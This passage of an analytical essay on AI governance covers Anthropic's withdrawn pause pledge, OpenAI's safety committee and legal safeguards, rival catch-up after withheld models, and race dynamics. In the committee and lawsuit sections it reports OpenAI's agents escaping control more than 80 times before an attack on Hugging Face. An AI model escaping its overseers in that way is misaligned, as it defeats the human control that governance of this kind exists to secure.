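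A promise to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer expects to gain $300 million by promising to pause if its safeguards are not ready, because customers and researchers prefer a company they trust. It thinks there is a 10% chance that it will have to pause, which would cost $2 billion, so the expected cost of keeping the promise is $200 million. The promise is worth making because its expected profit is $100 million.

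Now suppose the safeguards are late. The developer has already received its $300 million. Pausing would cost $2 billion, while breaking the promise would cost $500 million in lost trust, so the developer saves $1.5 billion by breaking it. The developer knew all these figures at the start. If customers had been able to work this out in advance, they would not have trusted the promise, and the developer would not have received the $300 million.

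In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling explored a remedy, giving up the freedom to change one's mind. He imagined a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. The seller can then believe that $16,000 is his limit. Similarly, the developer could sign a contract to pay an outside body $3 billion if it released a model without the promised safeguards. Pausing would then be cheaper, and people would have a reason to trust the promise from the start. The contract would work only if the developer could not cancel it. Anthropic's policy provided for no such payment, so withdrawing the pledge mainly harmed its reputation.

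A promise that can't be changed would have held Anthropic to a three-month testing schedule that the company came to think made its tests worse. Being able to revise a rule is useful when circumstances change unexpectedly. But Anthropic had foreseen the difficulty with rivals. It wrote about a race to the bottom in the first version of the policy and promised not to join one.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

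Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier, which could make the world more dangerous. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the week of the change, Transformer reported that OpenAI, a competitor, had raised $110 billion.

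The argument has some force, because a company that stops alone can't stop anyone else. But every developer can make the same argument, including the least careful. If four companies each keep going because the other three would, none of them pauses, although all four might prefer that everyone did. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties, such as regulators, to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. In June 2026 it offered to pause if other developers did too.

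Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It withdrew the pledge because of a forecast, before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. However, its models were getting closer to its thresholds. Two weeks earlier, it had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would not necessarily have forced a pause, because version 2.2 required only ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. The next threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, required much stronger security and was more likely to cause a long delay.

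Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that the company had never bound itself irrevocably, since it could always revise the policy, and that it had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He is right that Anthropic could revise the policy, and version 2.2 did contain such a warning. But his claim that the company had always given this warning is harder to reconcile with version 1.0, whose emergency exception concerned an imminent catastrophe rather than ordinary commercial rivals.

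Karnofsky's defence also supports one of the critics' main complaints. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the condition that really mattered was "whether Anthropic leadership actually thinks it's a good idea to pause". If so, outsiders could learn little from the pledge about what the company would do when it disagreed with its own earlier judgement, which is when a pledge is most useful. Another critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the change as abandoning an experiment in voluntary self-government. It argued against pausing merely because the old policy required it, since the company would then look as if it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold others back. But it also said that Anthropic will now do what it thinks is right, and outsiders must decide how far to trust it.

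A defender in the LessWrong discussion replied that policies like Anthropic's were always supposed to work by turning into regulation. He thought this had become extremely unlikely, so it made sense for Anthropic to rely on transparency instead. He may have been too pessimistic, since such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

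Other critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Her remarks appeared in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She also thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do.

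The timing also raised suspicion, because Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon that week over military use of its models and risked losing a $200 million contract. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites an unnamed source who said the two matters were unrelated. The policy offers some support for this, since it already contained the competitor clause in May 2025. The rewrite also did not grant the Pentagon's request to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

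### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains a narrower competitor clause. OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if another frontier developer has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy applied even if a rival was only about to cross a threshold, and it did not require Anthropic to remain safer than the rival.

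OpenAI's last condition sets a minimum for its safeguards, but a careless rival can lower that minimum. If safeguards could be scored out of ten, with OpenAI at eight and the rival at three, OpenAI could drop to four and still be more protective than the rival. It would also need the other conditions to be met, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are.

Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that some safeguards do society much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This gives the company more discretion than OpenAI's clause does, because no particular rival has to cross a particular threshold. Semafor noted that the heads of both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

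OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two causes, Astra's possible Critical rating in cybersecurity and the attack on Hugging Face. Both concern OpenAI's own models, but the new safeguards also affect how it competes. OpenAI now requires monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs, so a rival without such monitoring can train the same model with less computing. Developers are most tempted to use a competitor clause when safeguards add this much to their training. OpenAI was still using the framework's High and Critical levels when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In a rewrite, it could tighten, loosen or remove the competitor clause, and rivals would have no say.

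## OpenAI's safety committee and the power of later managers and owners

Anthropic's board could withdraw its pledge to pause without the consent of anyone outside the company. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 that a committee of its nonprofit parent would keep the power to halt a release, and it cannot end the agreement with California without that state's consent.

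### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later built its products through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI found that this structure made it difficult to raise capital and pay employees in shares, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

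State attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024 and coordinated it with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the two with prompting OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control.

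The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. OpenAI Group's charter is stricter on safety and security, where it requires directors to consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.

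The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own capability thresholds would allow the release. Its concerns are also wider than the catastrophic risks in the Preparedness Framework. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in an interview published in Fortune (2025) that they cover the whole range of safety issues in widely used AI.

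The memorandum also required the Foundation and the PBC to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The contract is not public, so outsiders don't know which decisions OpenAI counts as safety and security decisions, as Not For Private Gain points out.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the PBC's. Kolter, the chair, can attend every PBC board meeting and receives the information its directors get. According to The Decoder, the other three members in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The agreements let members other than the chair serve on both boards, and in September 2026 every Foundation director except Kolter did. Any other member who votes to halt a release is therefore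 also a director of the company that would lose the sales.

OpenAI had until late October 2026, a year after its restructuring, to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. It had not named one by September, although in July it had added two people to both boards.

### How long the undertakings last

The memorandum has no expiry date, and either side needs the other's written consent to terminate it. But the Foundation's control of the PBC depends on its Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. Several of OpenAI's promises last only as long as the Foundation holds those shares, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the shares.

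The Foundation must give California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC or to a charter amendment that would materially reduce the rights of the Class N shares. Bonta's office can hire experts to examine the plan at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum doesn't let the office veto the plan, so it would need grounds to challenge the plan in court.

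It is less clear whether the committee's own authority is protected. OpenAI agreed that the committee "will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. In the next sentence of the memorandum, the Foundation agreed to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, which implies that such changes are possible. If a future Foundation board gave notice and then abolished the power to halt releases, California could argue that OpenAI had broken its promise to preserve that power, and OpenAI could reply that the required notice had been given. The San Francisco Superior Court, which has jurisdiction over disputes under the memorandum, would have to decide.

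### From the Safety Advisory Group to the committee

In December 2023, OpenAI set up the Safety Advisory Group to advise its leadership on releases and gave the board a veto over the leadership's decisions, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). In September 2024, the Safety and Security Committee, until then a temporary body reviewing OpenAI's practices, took over the board's role in this process. The committee had already reviewed OpenAI's o1 model, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*.

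The approval chain makes stopping a model easier than releasing one. If the Safety Advisory Group recommends a release but the chief executive has doubts, the chief executive can hold the model back, and the committee has nothing to decide. If the chief executive approves the release, the committee can still demand more safeguards or refuse. The committee's halt binds management, which can't lift it.

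However, the committee can only stop what it knows about. In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. This wording does not guarantee that the committee will see every decision before a release. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. It was also not public whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes by OpenAI's agents before the attack on Hugging Face.

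The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and he recalled no pushback. The published extracts of his testimony do not identify the models or give the length of the delays. They show that the committee has delayed releases, but not that it has ever stopped one permanently or insisted on a delay that management strongly opposed.

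Kolter testified four months before OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, so neither request could have concerned that model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported the halt as the company's choice and quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, but did not mention the committee. There is no public evidence that the committee ordered the halt. It may have pressed for the halt in private, or management may have stopped the model before the committee had anything to veto.

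Observers of the restructuring disagreed about how much the committee would do. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told Route Fifty that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. A critic, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter's testimony partly answers Weissman, since a delay constrains the business, but the answer would be stronger if the committee had published its reasons.

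### What a later board can undo

Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law provides that a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. This authority belongs to whoever is on the board at the time, so if one board resolves never to release a certain model, a later board can normally rescind the resolution by majority vote. The Safety and Security Committee's powers also came from a board decision, a unanimous written consent by the nonprofit's board on 15 September 2024. Before the agreements with the attorneys general, a later board could have rescinded it in the same way.

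A company that wants a halt to outlast its current directors could write it into the charter. To amend a charter, the board must normally propose the change and shareholders with a majority of the votes must approve it, though the charter can require a larger majority. If lifting the halt required 80% of the votes, a shareholder with 21% could keep it in place, but a founder with 85% and control of the board could still lift it.

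The Foundation's Class N shares, a separate class, give it a veto over some of the PBC's decisions. The PBC cannot change its mission, sell material assets or create other shares that vote on directors without the Foundation's written approval, except for some shares it issues for acquisitions. A hostile investor would find this veto hard to get around. But in September 2026 the two boards had the same members, apart from Kolter, so mostly the same people would request the Foundation's approval and decide whether to give it.

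A contract still binds a company after the managers who signed it leave, but the other party can release the company from its promise, so it matters who that party is. For instance, the Foundation and the PBC could agree to amend the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Under the memorandum, they would have to send any material amendment to the attorney general promptly but would not need the attorney general's consent.

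Delaware law also limits how much authority a board can sign away. Before the investment bank Moelis & Company listed its shares in 2014, it agreed with its founder, Ken Moelis, that the board would need his prior approval for eighteen categories of decision. A pension fund that owned shares sued. In February 2024, in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that these approval rights violated section 141(a) because they took management of the company away from the board. The statute allows exceptions in a company's charter, so the company could have given its founder much of the same power there, where investors would have seen it.

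Delaware's legislature reversed the rule within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company promise a current or prospective shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will not take them without someone's consent, even if its charter does not provide for such promises. The contract may not include any term that would be unlawful in a charter. The section applies to old and new contracts, but not to lawsuits completed or pending by 1 August 2024, so it did not affect the Moelis case. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court overturned Laster's judgment because the pension fund had sued too late. The amendment remains the main authority for agreements of this kind.

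The Foundation is a shareholder of the PBC, so section 122(18) seems to allow its contract for the committee's approval right. A developer would be less sure that it could give a veto to an independent testing laboratory by contract, because the section covers contracts with shareholders. The developer could put the veto in its charter or perhaps make the laboratory a shareholder. A narrower promise to one customer, such as not to release a model until a test is complete, looks more like an ordinary commercial contract and is less likely to need the section's authorization.

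An undertaking to a regulator has an advantage because the regulator doesn't share the company's directors or depend on its profits. California has no commercial reason to let OpenAI abolish its committee. But voters elect the attorneys general in both California and Delaware, and a later one could agree to end the memorandum or decline to enforce it.

### Who could go to court

The memorandum sets no fine for breaking it. California would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI was in breach and ask for an order to comply. Not For Private Gain quotes Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Delaware also has its general authority over nonprofits.

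California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported Bonta's allegation that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The complaint brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Both rest on laws that apply to any business, whether or not it has signed an agreement with the state. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI developer had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported.

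The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of its agents. If a court counted each as one violation by both the Foundation and the PBC, the penalty would be a little over $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. It could be much larger if the court counted violations differently. The state is also seeking OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and an injunction, which could restrict how the company develops and tests models. Filing the suit did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra the next day.

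Members of the public have little chance of enforcing a PBC's purpose themselves. Under section 365 of the Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Section 367 lets shareholders sue over the directors' balancing of profit and purpose, but only if plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. If OpenAI were unlisted, plaintiffs would need about $25 billion worth of shares at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking in November. The Foundation owns enough to sue, though its directors would mostly be suing over their own decisions.

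Directors also have wide discretion in such a case. The law treats them as having met the duty to balance if they are informed and disinterested and someone of sound judgement would approve their decision. A PBC's board could probably defend either halting a model or releasing it if it had considered the evidence. OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety limits the reasons its directors may rely on, but they could still argue that a release served the mission.

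Musk instead sought damages, the reversal of the restructuring and the removal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that a federal jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and that Musk said he would appeal.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power over management and dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. D'Angelo stayed and later joined the safety committee.

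Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who left, said of the board in video testimony at the Musk trial, "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed," according to Courthouse News. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct if it had occurred, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's side still had to prove that it had occurred.

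The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman and kept it, but its membership changed. A chief executive who can't overrule a board may still outlast it if employees and investors support him and the directors fear that the company will collapse. The employees' threat to leave was credible because they could move to Microsoft almost at once.

A safety committee that halted a valuable model might face the same pressure, though probably less of it. Holding back one product threatens fewer jobs than removing a popular chief executive, and Kolter said he had met no resistance to the committee's delays. The agreements of 2025 would make it harder to abolish the committee during a crisis, because California would have to receive notice of the change. But the agreements would not stop members from resigning under pressure, and the Foundation's board could then fill the seats with people more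 willing to approve the release.

### Anthropic's trust and its share listing

Anthropic, also a Delaware PBC, added an outside body to its governance structure before it had public shareholders. The trustees of this body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, have no financial stake in the company. In 2023, Anthropic gave the trust a special class of shares that would let it elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported at the time that the founders were ceding control of their board.

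On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded that the founders would largely run the company indefinitely through a Class F share, that they and the employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that the Trust would run the company only after enough founders had left. thezvi also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

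Buyers of the public shares will have no say in how Anthropic is run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). If the company halts a model, new investors can't vote in directors who will release it. The same arrangement leaves the founders free to lift a halt. As long as they can overrule the Trust, it cannot keep a halt in place when they and the employees want to end it. The Trust would have the most influence over a halt under a later generation of managers.

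Anthropic's S-1 lists withholding and withdrawing models as a business risk. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that dangerous abilities might be discovered only after release, leading to "the need to withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. thezvi interprets Anthropic's position as being that it would not slow down the frontier on its own, apart from admitting embedded outside evaluators.

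These warnings do not commit Anthropic to halt anything, but they may make a halt easier to defend, because investors who lose money when the company withdraws a model will find it harder to claim that they were not warned. Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue over Anthropic's public purpose. Before listing, they would together need 2% of the shares, worth $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which is within the range of press estimates. After listing, they would need only $2 million worth.

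### If a buyer acquired a halted model

A company could also sell a model whose release it had halted. Suppose OpenAI agreed to sell the parameters of GPT-6.1 Astra to another developer for $5 billion. The PBC needs the Foundation's approval to sell "material assets" of the company as a whole, but $5 billion is 0.4% of a $1.25 trillion valuation, so OpenAI might argue that the sale was too small to need approval. The Foundation could answer that the model shared a base with OpenAI's later products and was worth more than its price.

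The committee might have a better claim to intervene in the sale of a model, since handing one to an outsider looks like a decision about safety and security. Whether its approval right covers such a sale depends on the unpublished contract. The duty to give California 21 days' notice applies to a change of control of the PBC, so it would not normally apply to the sale of one model.

A buyer that merged with the whole PBC would take on the PBC's contracts under Delaware law. The Foundation would have to approve the deal and notify California first. But if the Foundation gave up its Class N shares as part of the deal, the promises that depend on those shares would end, and the new owner could choose the directors.

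OpenAI could protect the halt by writing it into the sale contract. The buyer might promise not to release the model until an independent laboratory had approved it, to pay $10 billion if it broke that promise, and to make any later buyer accept the same terms. A court might refuse to enforce a payment that large if it looked like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. OpenAI could also waive the promise for a fee, unless the Foundation or the laboratory had its own right to enforce it. If the buyer published the model's parameters, OpenAI could sue for damages but could not get the copies back.

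## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview: what rivals did when a model was withheld

If rivals are free to act, one company's halt can keep a capability off the market for at most the time it takes one of them to build a model that has it. OpenAI ran into this limit in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model, and Anthropic ran into it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

### GPT-2 and its staged release

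GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it wrote unusually coherent prose for its time. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The company was concerned that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam, so it released a version with 124 million parameters instead.

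OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce and publish its results. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time while selected partners studied those it still held back. It released the 355-million-parameter version that month, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the delay let OpenAI analyse the risks of each size before it published the next.

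By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size copy. That month, two master's students at Brown University published one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that the students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code of a similar model called Grover, assembled their own collection of web pages and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Google provided the cloud computing, worth about $50,000. On most standard collections of text, their model predicted words about as well as OpenAI's.

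The halt had therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for a little over six months. The students argued that withholding GPT-2 offered little protection because so many people could copy it, and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. One of them, Vanya Cohen, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that the halt slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

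Others withheld or delayed their own models. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his copy, but changed his mind after discussing it with researchers. Hugging Face decided not to release some of its language models, and Grover's developers released theirs in stages. OpenAI could not have stopped any of them from publishing, but its example seems to have influenced several.

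When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers also found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already available, rating it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. Other developers had released larger models since August, and OpenAI conceded that a motivated person could replicate a language model without its help. But the students' copy probably did not force the release, because OpenAI was already planning in August to release the full model within a few months. It said it was completing the staged release partly to give later developers a full example to learn from.

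### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said that the company did not plan to make it generally available. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon and wanted the people who maintain important software to fix it first. The company also needed better safeguards against the most dangerous outputs before it could offer such a model to everyone.

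Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected users. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which builds rival models. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

Anthropic estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with cyber abilities similar to Mythos Preview's, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) indicate that this estimate was too long. AISI built a simulated corporate network in which a model must complete a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview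 was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed it, in 2 of 10 runs.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 and became the first model to complete a second, harder simulation. Ten runs are too few for a fine comparison, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would score anywhere from 1 to 5 in more than 90% of such tests. The results suggest that GPT-5.5 was close to the first version of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic may have moved further ahead with the newer one. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the scores do not show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

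OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 in three weeks in response to Anthropic's announcement. The two companies had developed models with similar abilities at almost the same time. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and offered a less restricted one to vetted defenders, so the public still did not get everything Anthropic was withholding.

Epoch AI noted that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened if either company had released its model without safeguards.

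On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access to Mythos Preview for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The company wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a generally available model of the same class, alongside Claude Mythos 5. The US government soon suspended access to both. Anthropic had withheld this class of model from general release for nine weeks and had decided for itself when to stop. It did not have to lift the restriction on Mythos Preview to do so, just as OpenAI could later release GPT-6.2 Astra without lifting its halt on GPT-6.1 Astra.

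### How far open-weight models trail

A rival's closed model weakens a halt, but the rival still controls it. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, and its users can remove the safeguards. Once such a model matches the one a developer is withholding, the halt no longer does much to prevent misuse.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it reached the level of a closed model that was almost seven months old. AISI trusts the four-month figure more because it has many more short tasks than simulations. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

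A halt by one developer can delay public access to a capability for roughly as long as open-weight developers take to catch up. Suppose a developer finishes a dangerous model in January and open-weight developers are six months behind. Withholding the model until April delays public access by three months, but withholding it for two years delays access by only about six months. An open-weight equivalent appears in July, and after that the main effect of withholding the model is that the developer loses sales.

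If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warned against such projections because its measurements covered the steady progress up to February and might not apply to the larger jump that followed. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, still trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

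Observers disagree about how unusual the jump was. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest advances it has seen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the cyber abilities of current models follow a long-standing trend. If it is right, other developers are likely to catch up at about the usual speed. That would be quick, because AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. A developer whose model could handle tasks half as long as the leader's would need one doubling to reach the leader's current level.

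A halt may itself lengthen the gap, because rivals cannot distil a model they cannot use. Distillation means improving a model by training it on the outputs of a better one, and the Forum warns that some developers do this without permission. A leak, however, can end a halt at once. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and someone leaked the parameters 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Anthropic's partners also use Mythos Preview through hosted services, so they do not need copies of its parameters, but Anthropic still has to guard its own copies.

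### The unilateralist's curse

More than five groups replicated GPT-2, and one group's decision was enough to put a full-size copy on the internet. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this kind of problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. The more people there are, the more likely at least one will be too optimistic, even if all of them mean well.

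Suppose five developers have each built a model that would do more harm than good if released. Each tests its model carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 41%. With ten developers, it would be about 65%. If one of the five halts its model, there is still about a 34% chance that at least one of the other four releases.

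If all five developers relied on the same test, which misled either all of them or none, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to 10%. If they instead tested separately, compared results and followed the majority, a mistaken release would require at least three of the five to be wrong, and the chance of that is just under 1%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg similarly recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement and be slower to act on their own. Leahy did this when he listened to other researchers and did not release his copy of GPT-2.

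But even after developers share evidence, one that is still convinced its model is safe can release it against the majority's view, unless it has agreed to let the others overrule it.

The argument also depends on the release being a mistake. This was not clear with GPT-2, since OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, and the students who published their copy may have judged the risk better than OpenAI did. If the developer that halts is wrong, it is useful that others can go ahead. The 41% figure is also for well-meaning developers who sometimes misjudge a risk, while commercial rivals have the added motive of wanting to win.

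### A race between developers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that incentive in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

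In the model, a team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's safe victory depends on its enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, it values the rival's victory as much as its own, and at an enmity of 1, it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If enmity is 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. If the leader chose 0.7, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.35 for letting the leader win, so it would overtake. The leader therefore chooses 0.6 and accepts a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the leader can choose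 only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

More teams, or more enmity between them, can make a disaster more likely, especially when cutting precautions helps a team more than skill does. The most surprising result is that the risk grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because teams that know the race is close have a reason to cut precautions.

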